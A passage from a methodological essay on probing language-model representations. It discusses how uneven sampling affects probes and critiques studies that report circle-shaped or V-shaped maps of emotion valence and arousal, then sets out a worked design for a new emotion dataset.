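The model is the same in all three rows, but whether the first feature is valence or arousal depends on the dataset. A researcher can still recover the square by keeping both features and multiplying their values by the vectors u₁ and u₂, which undoes the standardisation. The picture changes with the dataset if the researcher keeps only the first feature or plots the feature values without this multiplication.

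The same reasoning applies to the American states. Suppose a model separates each of two states from all the others by a distance of 1, with a nuisance variance of 0.1 in each direction. If one state has 10% of the places in the dataset and the other has 1%, the features that single them out have R² values of about 0.47 and 0.09. The second state may be absent from the first 32 features only because the dataset includes few places there.

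Modell fitted the probe on works in their original proportions but tested steering on 200 works from each decade. He also reported the results by decade, which revealed differences that an overall average would have hidden. How well steering worked and which layer worked best both depended heavily on the target year, and steering towards the 1950s made the model less likely to answer with a year at all.

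### Four remedies and what they cost

Balanced subsampling discards texts until every concept value has the same number of them. *Population-genetic comparison of the Sorbian isolate population in Germany* reports subsampling people in this way before PCA. Three of its groups had 1,336, 140 and 80 people, and each was cut to 50, so the largest lost 96% of its members. The researchers kept the people least related to one another. For texts, the equivalent would be to keep those with different authors, topics and templates.

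Capping the number of examples per value is a weaker form of subsampling. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000, which limits the recent decades but adds no one to the early ones. The cap allows up to 105,000 names, but the dataset has only 37,539, so at least 190 of the 300 decades must fall short of the cap.

Weighting by inverse frequency keeps all the texts and gives those at rare values more influence. If every text has the same nuisance variance, we can calculate how many evenly split texts would give an equally precise result when both values count equally:

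| Texts at the common and the rare value | Left after subsampling | Equivalent number with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 900 and 100 | 200 | 360 |
| 990 and 10 | 20 | 40 |

Weighting the rare texts more heavily is more efficient, but it can't make up for a severe shortage of them. It also magnifies their peculiarities. If one author wrote all ten, that author's style accounts for half of the weighted dataset.

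For continuous concepts, the frequency of a value is hard to define because two texts seldom have exactly the same valence. Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, smooth the distribution so that nearby values contribute to each other's frequency. This makes sense because a probe can also learn about a rare value from its neighbours. *Survey on Imbalanced Data, Representation Learning and SEP Forecasting* (2023) describes basing weights on the smoothed frequencies and warns that the width of the smoothing matters. Smoothing too narrowly can give single texts enormous weights, while smoothing too widely hides which values are rare.

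Ren and colleagues found in artificial data that the error of reweighted regression grew as the labels became more skewed. Their alternative changes the loss for each text to

−log N(y; ŷ, σ²) + log ∫ N(y′; ŷ, σ²) p_train(y′) dy′

where ŷ is the prediction and N is a bell curve centred on it with variance σ². The first part is ordinary squared error, apart from constants. The second is large when the prediction lies near common labels, so it counteracts the lean towards them. If all labels are equally common, it is the same for every prediction and the method reduces to ordinary regression. The method assumes that texts with a given label look the same in training and in use.

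Analysing centroids gives every value the same influence, however many texts it has. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves through centroids, but they first reduced the activations to 64 principal components, and answers with more prompts could still count for more in that step. The main drawback of using centroids is that those of rare values are noisy, so PCA on the centroids may produce an axis that mostly reflects noise in the rarest value.

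Reporting the error for each value shows where the probe fails, although it doesn't change the probe. Each value needs enough test texts. If a value has ten texts and the researcher holds out 20% of them for testing, the error for that value comes from two texts. R² is unsuitable here because it compares the error with the spread of the labels, and texts with the same value have identical labels, so there is no spread. The average error and its direction are more useful because they show whether the probe pulls rare values towards common ones.

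### Which distribution should a dataset have?

Whether uneven sampling is a flaw, as all four remedies assume, depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the arousal example, the prediction of 0.24 was too low for the texts at 0.6, but it was the best possible guess if those texts will remain nine times rarer wherever the probe is used. Ren and colleagues assume that all labels matter equally, which is reasonable for estimating people's ages but doesn't hold for every task.

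A probe that monitors a chatbot for users in distress might detect 90% of the distressed conversations and wrongly flag 5% of the others. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, about 95% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of real conversations involve distress, about 15% of its flags would be correct. The first figure describes how well the activations separate the two groups, but the chatbot's operator also needs the second.

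Uniform sampling suits claims about the shape of a whole concept, because it gives every part of the concept the same influence. But whether a dataset is uniform depends on how distance between values is measured, so the researcher has to choose a conceptual distance first. For example, if years from 1900 to 1999 are spread evenly on the calendar, half the texts come from after 1950, but if they are spread evenly on the scale log(2019 − year), which fitted GPT-2's geodesic distances best, half come from after 1970.

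Natural frequencies raise a similar problem, because novels, news and chatbot conversations contain different mixtures of emotions. Researchers who use natural frequencies should specify which kind of text they mean.

The frequencies in a model's training text are a separate matter, because they help to shape the representation itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measured the association between words i and j with a quantity close to

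log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ × Pⱼ) )

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each word occurs. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar. Karkada and colleagues proved that this pattern produces a circle for months in simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such co-occurrences. For years, which don't wrap around, it produces an open, rippled curve. The predicted shapes closely matched those they found in large language models.

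In this theory, how common a word is doesn't matter by itself. If "December" became twice as frequent near every other word, Pᵢⱼ and Pᵢ would both double and the association would stay the same. The association depends on how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would suggest. The effect also involves many words at once. When the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months, the embeddings still placed the months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") in a circle in the right order, because other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to reconstruct it.

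The exact formulas assume evenly spaced values. American states are spaced unevenly, so Karkada and colleagues had to compute the axes numerically, and they found only a qualitative match with the theory. Their proofs also concern word embeddings, while a language model's representation of a word changes with the context. The theory is therefore better evidence about where such shapes come from than about their exact proportions in a particular model.

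Resampling a probing dataset can't undo the effects of training, and that shouldn't be the goal. If a model places recent years further apart than early ones, that spacing is part of f(z). A uniform dataset shows this unevenness without adding more from the sampling.

| Frequencies | Question they help to answer |
|---|---|
| Uniform over the concept | How does the model represent the whole range of values? |
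| Natural, in a stated kind of text | How well will a probe work there, and how much do activations vary with the concept? |
| Those in the training text | Why does the representation have this shape? |

A researcher who wants to answer both of the first two questions should collect equal numbers of texts for each value and then reweight them. Suppose the natural proportions are 99 to 1. A thousand texts split evenly between the two values, when weighted to match those proportions, give estimates as precise as those from about 510 texts collected at natural frequencies. If the thousand texts are instead collected at natural frequencies and weighted to count both values equally, the estimates are only as precise as those from 40 evenly split texts. Reweighting the evenly split texts requires knowing the natural proportions, which the researcher can estimate from a separate sample that needs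 labels but no activations.

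## Why studies of valence and arousal find different shapes

Two studies used the same collection of Reddit comments to map emotions inside language models but found different shapes. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a circle like Russell's. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a V, with neutral comments at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. The shapes differ most in where calm emotions lie. Contentment is as far from neutral as excitement is on a circle with neutral in the middle, whereas calm emotions are close to neutral on a V.

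Three other studies used stories. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the authors' employer, Anthropic. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of that work on two small open models. Bigelow and colleagues mapped six emotions using the story ratings described at the start.

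| Study | Emotions kept | Examples of each | How it places emotions | Reference positions | Reported structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 27 | Not reported | Axes fitted to ratings | The model's own ratings; NRC-VAD | Circle |
| Choi and Weber | 20 or 16, including neutral | 101 to 2,212, or 103 to 1,293 | Probe accuracy for each pair | ANEW | V |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 | 1,200 stories | PCA | Human ratings of 45 of the words | Valence and arousal as main axes |
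| van der Ben and colleagues | 171 | 9 stories from each of two writers | PCA | NRC-VAD | Clear valence, weaker arousal |
| Bigelow and colleagues | 6 | Up to 1,000 sentences | A map that preserves neighbours | Russell and Mehrabian's coordinates | Curved map |

### One collection, two datasets

Both studies use GoEmotions, which Choi and Weber describe as 58,009 English comments, each labelled by three or five raters using 27 emotions and neutral. Sun and colleagues describe it as 211,225 text samples. That is 3.64 samples per comment, as we would expect if 32% of the comments had five raters, the rest had three, and each rater's answer counted as a sample. Sun and colleagues therefore probably counted annotations, although they don't say so.

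If so, one comment can contribute to several centroids. A comment that two raters labelled "joy" and a third labelled "excitement" would count twice towards joy and once towards excitement. If such shared comments make up 30% of both centroids, subtracting one centroid from the other cancels them and makes the distance 30% shorter than it would be without them. Emotions that people often confuse would then look close together in the model partly because their centroids share comments.

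Choi and Weber kept only comments with a single label on which several raters agreed, about 83% of the collection. They then removed every comment that the model under study classified wrongly. The two studies therefore probably used different datasets drawn from the same source. They also had no models in common, and one took activations from the last token while the other averaged them over all tokens.

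### Axes fitted to 27 words

For each of 27 emotions, Sun and colleagues computed a vector by averaging the activations over its comments and subtracting the average for neutral comments. They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal from −1 to 1, and averaged its answers to three versions of the question. They reduced the emotion vectors to a few principal components and predicted the ratings from those components using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The two sets of weights gave a valence axis and an arousal axis, which they made perpendicular.

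In Llama 3.1 8B, positions along these axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The paper describes no held-out emotions, so the correlations appear to come from the same 27 emotions that determined the axes. With so few emotions, even random ratings can give a high correlation. If the regression has k components, n emotions and no penalty, random ratings give

expected R² = k / (n − 1)

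With 27 emotions, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62 for 10 components and about 0.88 for 20, slightly above the 0.87 for arousal. The penalty lowers these values by an amount that depends on its strength, and the paper doesn't report the number of components, so we can't tell how much of the 0.87 correlation would hold for new emotions.

The evidence is stronger for valence than for arousal. The first principal component, which PCA computes without using any ratings, correlated with valence at 0.89 in one layer. No single component correlated with arousal above 0.54.

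Replacing the model's ratings with human ones from NRC-VAD left the valence correlation at 0.97 and raised the arousal correlation to 0.95. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on the model rating itself, but in-sample fitting is still a problem.

The researchers also tried the axes on 44,728 words from NRC-VAD, nearly all of them new. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so positions on the arousal axis accounted for only about 5% of the variation in human ratings. The NRC-VAD arousal scores are too reliable for noise in the ratings to explain this. Sun and colleagues say that arousal often depends on a situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply. That may be right, but the test changed two things at once by using new items and replacing whole comments with single words. A better test would leave out one emotion at a time, fit everything on the other 26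 and predict the missing emotion's position from its comments.

### What the circularity score measures

To measure how circular the map was, Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the 27 positions and computed

circularity = average distance from the centre / standard deviation of those distances

Points exactly on a circle would have no variation in distance from its center, so the score would be infinite. The reported scores were 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B.

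A uniformly filled disc has no ring, so its score is a useful reference. If its radius is 1, the average distance from the centre is 2/3 and the standard deviation is √(1/18), which gives a score of 2√2, or about 2.83. Scores from samples of 27 points would typically differ from this by nearly 0.5. Qwen3-14B therefore scores about the same as a filled disc, Qwen3-8B slightly higher and Llama clearly higher. This comparison isn't a formal test, partly because fitting the centre to the points raises the score. Choosing the layer with the highest score would raise it further. The three scores come from layers 5, 6 and 24, while the published plot of Llama's circle comes from layer 31.

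A high score doesn't require points all the way round, either. Two tight groups on opposite sides of the centre would score very highly, and the emotions in GoEmotions come close to forming two groups. These are Llama's ratings of the 27 words:

| Region | Number of emotions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and activated | 12 | Joy, excitement, gratitude |
| Unpleasant and activated | 12 | Anger, fear, disgust |
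| Unpleasant and calm | 2 | Sadness, disappointment |
| Pleasant, with an arousal of exactly 0 | 1 | Relief |
| Pleasant and calm | 0 | |

None of the words has a valence between −0.30 and 0.50. Fitting a circle to the ratings gives a circularity of about 5.7, higher than for any of the three models, even though a third of that circle, from sadness round to relief, contains no emotions. Sun and colleagues chose the axes to reproduce these ratings, so some of the circularity in the activations may come from the ratings. As they note, their method doesn't guarantee a circle, but a method that fits two well-separated groups is likely to give a high score.

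### A circle and a V can describe the same points

The model didn't rate the word "neutral", but if neutral belongs at zero on both scales, it would lie about a fifth of the way from the centre of the fitted circle to its edge, much as Russell's theory predicts. It would also lie in the gap between the two groups and below nearly all the other emotions, as in a V. Someone could describe these 28 points as a circle with a third missing or as a V with two emotions, sadness and disappointment, out of place.

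Subtracting the neutral average can't have produced the circle. It moves all 27 emotions by the same vector, and Sun and colleagues then centred the vectors, which cancels that shift. However, the plot has no neutral point, which could affect the shape a reader sees. The researchers already have the neutral centroid, so they could add it without collecting more data.

Their steering experiment also produced a pattern that resembles a V. They pushed Llama's activations along the axes while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, and a separate model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Steering towards pleasant text raised arousal by 0.49, and towards unpleasant text by 0.22. Steering along the arousal axis raised arousal by 0.50 in one direction but lowered it by only 0.16 in the other, so calm text was harder to produce than activated text. These scores may be unreliable because the scoring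 model was trained on EmoBank, where raters agreed poorly about arousal.

### A V from probe accuracy

Choi and Weber asked each model to choose one emotion for every comment from a randomly ordered list, and recorded its activations. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on equal numbers of comments and measured its accuracy on the held-out 20%. They used that accuracy as the distance between the two emotions, then applied multidimensional scaling to turn the table of distances into a two-dimensional map.

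The map was compared with human ratings from ANEW using a Procrustes alignment and 2,000 shuffles of the emotion labels. The alignment was significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. These are far more than the roughly 5% of layers that would pass by chance, even though neighbouring layers aren't independent. This supports the claim that the models place emotions in roughly the right positions. It isn't evidence for a V over a circle, because the test compares positions with ANEW and doesn't fit either shape.

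The evidence for the V itself is mostly visual, and using accuracy as a distance can create a V from a straight line. Accuracy can't go above 1, so it compresses long distances. If nuisance variation follows a bell curve and two centroids are D standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(D / 2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Suppose an unpleasant emotion, neutral and a pleasant emotion lie on a straight line in steps of 3. Each outer emotion is separable from neutral with an accuracy of 0.93, and the outer two are separable from each other with an accuracy of 0.999. On a straight line, the longest distance would have to be 0.93 + 0.93 = 1.86. Distances of 0.93, 0.93 and 0.999 instead form a triangle, with neutral at the point of a V and an angle of about 65° between the arms.

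Choi and Weber also used Isomap, which draws a map from estimated geodesic distances. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how many neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data. In one dimension, Isomap scored considerably higher than ordinary scaling, with a median improvement of 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With more dimensions, there was almost no improvement. They suggest that Isomap unrolls the V into a line. But it would also unroll a V that came from compressed distances, because it replaces the longest distances with sums of shorter ones.

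The distances in Gemma have little room to vary, because average accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer. They effectively occupied about 17 dimensions, close to the 19 that twenty equally distant emotions would occupy, so a two-dimensional map can show only a small part of the differences. Some of the distances are also noisy. For a pair with 101 comments on each side, the test set has about 40 comments, so an accuracy of 0.9 is uncertain by about 0.05, which is half the range between 0.9 and 1.

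Compression is less likely to be the whole explanation because a different distance measure gave similar results. Choi and Weber repeated the analysis with 1 minus the cosine similarity between centroids, which needs no classifier and has no comparable ceiling on these scales. They report the same clustering, and significant alignment with ANEW across all layers. They say their main findings hold with this measure, but don't report a separate measurement of the V. A simple measurement would be the angle at neutral between the average pleasant and average unpleasant centroids, corrected for noise with the split-half method.

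They found another V in recordings of brain activity from 123 people who watched emotional video clips. Since they again used classification accuracy as the distance, the agreement could come from the brain, from the method or from both.

### What selection by the model's success removes

Gemma classified only 19.4% of the comments correctly and Mistral 13.7%. Both did much better than the 3.6% expected from guessing among 28 labels, but more than four fifths of the comments still dropped out. Choi and Weber then kept only emotions with at least 100 correctly classified comments, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

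The emotions that dropped out were not random. By Llama's ratings, the five least activated emotions in GoEmotions are sadness, disappointment, relief, remorse and grief.

| Emotion | Llama's arousal rating | Correct comments, Gemma | Correct comments, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | −0.60 | 235 | 744 |
| Disappointment | −0.47 | 439 | 93 |
| Relief | 0.00 | 55 | 40 |
| Remorse | 0.07 | 58 | None listed |
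| Grief | 0.20 | None listed | None listed |

Gemma's map lost three of the five emotions and Mistral's lost four. These emotions are the most useful for telling a circle from a V, because a circle needs points at the bottom on both sides of neutral. Some may have missed the threshold because they are rare in GoEmotions, not because they are hard for the models. Neutral only just qualified in Mistral, with 103 correct comments, and four fewer would have removed it from the map.

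Selection also changes which comments represent the remaining emotions. Choi and Weber analyzed the misclassified comments separately and found that their activations lay between the emotion chosen by the human raters and the one chosen by the model. Removing these comments therefore leaves a gap between emotions and makes the classifiers more accurate. A model's activations may change gradually from joy to excitement, but they would still appear to form two separate groups in a dataset that keeps only the model's correct answers.

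The remaining comments are probably easy ones, such as those that contain "thanks" or "I love". Gemma's classifiers were already over 90% accurate in the earliest layers, which would make sense if single words often reveal the label. The activations also come from a prompt that asks for a classification, so later layers may contain the answer the model is about to give. Because only correct answers were kept, that answer always matches the label.

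The published results don't show whether any of this creates the V. A researcher could test this by repeating the analysis on a random sample of all the agreed comments, with the same number for each emotion as in the correct set. If the V appears in both sets, selection among comments isn't the cause. A second run should include the emotions that missed the threshold.

One argument for keeping only the comments a model classifies correctly is that their labels are more likely to match the emotion the model detected. If the model misreads an angry, sarcastic comment as joyful, we learn little from its activation about how it represents anger. But excluding such comments limits the results to clear cases that the model gets right.

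### Anthropic's 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, or 205,200 stories in total. Using the same topics for all the emotions should keep topic from biasing comparisons between them.

For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, averaged the results across stories, and subtracted the overall mean. They also found the principal components that explained half the variation in activations on a set of neutral texts, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. This differs from how GoEmotions uses neutral text. Removing these directions could remove part of a concept if the neutral texts varied along it, but the researchers report that their qualitative findings also hold without this step.

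Across the 45 emotions that were also in the human study, the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66. With so few emotions, the 95% interval for the arousal correlation runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.80. This evidence is stronger than a high in-sample correlation from a regression, because PCA finds the axes without using the ratings. Still, the two components account for only 26% and 15% of the variance among the emotion vectors, so more than half of it lies in other directions.

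Sofroniew and colleagues say that the result coarsely reproduces Russell's arrangement, and they present it as a check on their vectors. They weren't surprised by it and would expect a simple embedding model to give something similar. They didn't fit a circle or compare one with a V. Two axes can correlate with valence and arousal whether the points form a circle, a V or a filled plane.

Their list does include "calm" and "serene", so their data could help settle the question. The researchers would need to include neutral as a point on the map and measure whether calm, pleasant emotions are as far from it as activated ones are. The neutral stories should cover the same 100 topics.

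### Two models and two sets of stories

van der Ben and colleagues used the same 171 emotions with two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories, and the researchers ran both models on both sets. This lets us see the effect of changing the stories while the model stays the same. The table gives the highest correlation in any layer between the first component and valence, and between the second component and arousal.

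| Model studied | Stories written by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.21 (layer 1) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.20 (layer 40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.43 (layer 36) |

The choice of story set had little effect on the results for valence but a large effect on those for arousal. In layer 26 of Apertus, the arousal correlation was 0.06 with one set and 0.45 with the other. With 171 emotions, a correlation of 0.15 is significant at the 5% level in a single layer, so the highest value among 31 or 40 layers could approach 0.20 by chance. The Apertus stories therefore provide little evidence that arousal is the second component in either model.

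Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma wrote stories with more variation in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they haven't checked this. The small sample of stories could also matter. Each set has only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in Anthropic's study, so the centroids are much noisier. Nine stories also can't cover 100 topics, so topics differ between emotions. A second batch of stories from each writer would show whether the difference between the two sets is stable.

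The results also depended on the layer. For Gemma on its own stories, the correlation between valence and the first component fell from 0.83 in layer 16 to 0.14 in layer 17. In Apertus, it stayed near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose above 0.7. A study that examined only layer 17 would have found almost no correlation in either model.

Valence may have moved to a later component after layer 16 because something else began to vary more, not because Gemma lost information about valence. The overall arrangement of the emotions remained similar across layers, with a similarity score of at least 0.73 out of 1 between any two layers. Predicting the valence of held-out emotions from all the components would show whether Gemma lost this information or the components only changed order.

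### Six emotions at their most extreme

Bigelow and colleagues built their map from Llama 3.1 8B's ratings of happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. To mark the outer edges of the map, they took the 1,000 highest-rated points in the stories for each emotion, with at most three from any one story. Passages with mild or mixed emotions therefore had little influence on the map's shape.

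Distances between the six emotions on a map made from the model's ratings correlated at 0.92 with distances on a map made from its activations. Distances on the map of ratings also correlated at 0.93 with distances between human coordinates for valence and arousal. This second result concerns the answers the model gave when asked, though it is sometimes easy to misread as a result about activations.

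A shuffle test on six emotions can't give a p-value below 1/720, or about 0.0014. The reported p-value is below 0.001, so it must come from another test, perhaps one that treats the 15 pairs of emotions as independent.

Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, describes the emotions as lying along a curved structure. The map comes from UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it can distort the distances between groups, so a curve on the map may not be a curve in the activations. The six emotions also can't show whether the shape is a circle or a V, because sadness is the only low-arousal emotion among them.

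### Which explanations have support

Several differences between the studies could explain the circle and the V, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Difference | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Texts | Changing the stories changes the arousal result in two models. Nobody has tested the effect on the circle or the V. |
| Layer | The link between valence and the first component depends on the layer. An effect on the shape is plausible. |
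| Model | Two models differ in the layers where this link is strong. The circle and the V come from different models, so a difference in shape is possible but untested. |
| Emotions included | The threshold removed most of the least activated emotions. An effect on the shape is plausible. |
| Distance | Accuracy can bend a straight line into a V. The cosine check suggests that this isn't the full explanation. |
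| Neutral baseline | Subtracting neutral can't create the circle. Leaving neutral off the plot could hide a V. |

Sun and colleagues most plausibly found much the same arrangement as Choi and Weber, with a pleasant group and an unpleasant group, but described it differently. One team left out the neutral point and fitted a circle, while the other included it and saw a V. But the teams used different models and comments, so the arrangement could really differ between the models.

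A rerun could separate most of these explanations. A researcher would take the comments on which the raters agreed, run them through one model with one prompt, and keep the activations from one layer. Four choices would then vary independently:

- All the agreed comments, or only those the model classified correctly, with equal numbers of each emotion in both sets.
- All the emotions with enough comments, or only those that passed Choi and Weber's threshold.
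- Split-half distances between centroids, or probe accuracy.
- Neutral as a point on the map, or no neutral point.

This gives 16 maps from the same activations. If the V appears in every map that uses accuracy as the distance and in no others, the choice of distance is responsible. If it appears only in maps made with the shorter list of emotions, the emotions missing from that list are responsible. The researcher would repeat the analysis in several layers and in at least one model from each of the two original studies.

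The same numerical criterion should decide between a circle and a V for every map, because judging by eye could favour either. If neutral is included, one option is to compare the distances from neutral to the lowest-arousal and highest-arousal emotions. These distances should be about equal on a circle, while on a V the lowest-arousal emotions should be closer to neutral. The criterion should use distances in the model's full activation space as well as on the map, since two dimensions may hide part of the difference.

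A rerun could explain why the two published maps look different, but it couldn't show whether the curve continues from relief through contentment and serenity to boredom and sadness, because GoEmotions has no emotion that Llama rated as both pleasant and calm. Testing that would require new texts about those emotions.

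## A worked dataset design for valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues reported a circle, and Choi and Weber reported a V. The two shapes differ most for calm, pleasant emotions, which GoEmotions lacks but a new dataset could include. The design below uses 45 cells, 8 topics and 1,800 texts. These numbers are illustrative, and a real project would adjust them after a pilot.

### The claim and the grid

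The researcher fixes the claim before anyone writes a text. In this example, it is that calm texts lie as far from neutral as activated texts of the same valence, at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B chosen in advance. A disc centred on neutral fits this claim, while in a V the calm texts lie closer to neutral. The researcher estimates squared distances with the split-half method, averages them separately over the calm and activated cells, and takes the square root of the calm-to-activated ratio. Setting thresholds beforehand, such as below 0.75 for a V and above 0.9 for the claim, can prevent people from interpreting a result of 0.8 either way.

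Eight bands per scale give 64 cells, each 0.25 wide. Suppose a pilot leaves 45 of them:

| Cells left out | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corners, where valence and arousal are both extreme | 12 | They lie outside Russell's disc, so the claim doesn't cover them |
| Arousal below −0.75 | 4 | Some readers always chose a higher rating, so no average was this low |
| Arousal above 0.75, valence from −0.25 to 0.25 | 2 | Half the readers were thrilled and half horrified, so only the average was neutral |
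| Valence below −0.75, arousal from −0.5 to −0.25 | 1 | Every text turned out less unpleasant or more activated |

Except at the corners, these cells are empty because the search for suitable texts failed. A better writer could still fill them, so the researcher should publish the failed texts with their ratings.

The grid is no longer symmetrical, so the test uses only calm cells whose mirror image in the activated half is also filled. There are 13 such pairs with arousal between 0.25 and 0.75 in either direction. The neutral point is the average of the four cells around the centre. Valence also varies more than arousal across the 45 cells (standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.43). This would favour valence in PCA, so the test uses distances instead.

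### Topics and number of texts

Every cell gets five texts on each of eight topics, which makes 40 texts per cell and 1,800 in all. Each topic has to allow every emotion, so broad settings such as work, money, health, food, travel, housing, family and sport are safer than specific situations. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) lists 100 story topics, and several already imply an emotion, such as a student learning that a scholarship application has failed.

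Similar crossed designs exist for emotion labels. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 23 emotions, 25 topics and five stories for each combination, or 2,875 stories. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used 96 short texts about eight emotions, with each emotion in three kinds of situation. If a model encodes topic instead of emotion, its activations for grief after a bereavement should be closer to those for other texts about bereavement than to those for grief over a lost career.

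That set of 96 was too small for some questions. In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) explains that the tests had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in cosine similarity only if it was at least 0.009, while the observed differences were between 0.001 and 0.005. If the smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, detecting 0.005 takes about three times as many texts, and 0.001 takes 81 times as many. Keeman's larger set has 192 emotional texts, which by this rule lowers the threshold only to about 0.006. Forty texts per cell may also be too few, so the researcher should estimate the noise from a pilot before building the full set.

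### Found text and generated text

Generated text suits the main grid better than found text, such as the sentences in EmoBank, because a language model can write for all 360 combinations of cell and topic. In found text, topic and emotion are correlated, and the researcher can't request more examples for a cell that has few. The main drawback of generated text is its narrow range of style. Found text has naturally varied wording, and its writers had no target emotion in mind.

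Most comparisons find generated text less varied than human text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), model answers scored 79.6 for lexical diversity and human answers 89.2, though the model answers were about three times as long. Larger models didn't score significantly higher. Model answers were also slightly less varied in meaning, with an average cosine distance of 0.951, compared with 0.971 for human answers. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, found that generated text had lower lexical diversity in all but two of the studies it covered.

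Newer models aren't reliably better. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from 2024 or earlier used a narrower range of words and sentence structures than base models from before 2023. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4.5 had higher lexical diversity than older ChatGPT models but was less like human writers across six measures. All these models are now old, so the researcher should measure how varied the texts are from whichever model is used.

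Mixing several models may not add much variety. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) measured variety with entropy, which is higher when a text uses more options and uses them more evenly. On one measure, human news scored 3.342, the most varied model 3.284 and all the models pooled 3.265. On another measure, lexical types, most models scored higher than the human texts, so the conclusion depends partly on what the researcher counts.

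A narrow style is most harmful when it differs between cells, because it doesn't cancel when centroids are compared. In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025), generated texts about joy and pleasure were less varied than those about other emotions. If the same happened here, the centroids for pleasant cells could reflect a few stock phrases. *Emo Pillars* (2025) proposes basing each text on a different existing story and writing from the perspectives of several characters, which should also work here.

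The design therefore uses three sources for every cell and topic. Two language models write two texts each, and a person writes the fifth. This gives 720 texts from each model and 360 from people, enough to check whether the main result also holds for human writing. All texts should be about 100 words long. Existing texts with ratings, such as those in EmoBank, can serve as a separate test set.

### From template pairs to template families

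The 40 texts in a cell should differ in structure, but the same structures should appear in every cell. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can be adapted for this. Its datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy started from 30,000 templates, each one to three sentences long, taken from old books. GPT-4o followed the structure of each template to write one text with the concept and one without it. For ambition, a line in which Miss Anstice wants the girls to understand something led to a text about Jake, who aims to reach a million followers, and a text without ambition about Sarah, who needs her followers to see a post. The setting, such as politics or sport, changed every five examples.

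GPT-4o then labelled all the texts again, without relying on the writer's intent. The researchers refined the labelling prompt until its answers matched more than 90% of at least 360 human labels for each concept. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, and removed pairs containing obvious word stems, such as "ambit" and "aspir" for ambition. This left 8,296 to 15,350 texts per concept.

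The method separates a concept from similar ones only through a written definition. Envy, for example, is defined as resentment or discontent about an advantage that someone else has and the subject wants, which excludes annoyance at bad weather and admiration without discontent. But the prompt for the negative texts specified material irrelevant to envy, so few of them are likely to be about similar concepts. A probe that detects any kind of discontent could therefore score well on this dataset, and Abdelwahab and colleagues didn't test for that.

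The choice of comparison texts matters here, as it did for the depression direction. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, discusses a "pain direction" that other researchers found in language models. Its cosine similarity with the fear direction was 0.12 when the comparison texts for pain included fearful sentences, and 0.58 when the researchers used the same neutral comparison texts for both directions.

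On the valence-arousal plane, a cell's near relatives are its neighbouring cells. The design therefore replaces each pair with a family of 45 texts, one for each cell, all written from the same template. Each of the eight topics has five templates, which gives 40 families and 1,800 texts. Every cell uses the same 40 templates. For the split-half estimates, the researcher keeps all the texts in a family in the same half.

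### Words that give the answer away

Even when examples have matching structure, a probe can detect a concept from their vocabulary. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the token embeddings that enter Llama-3-8B's first layer, before the model has combined the words, and a probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy.

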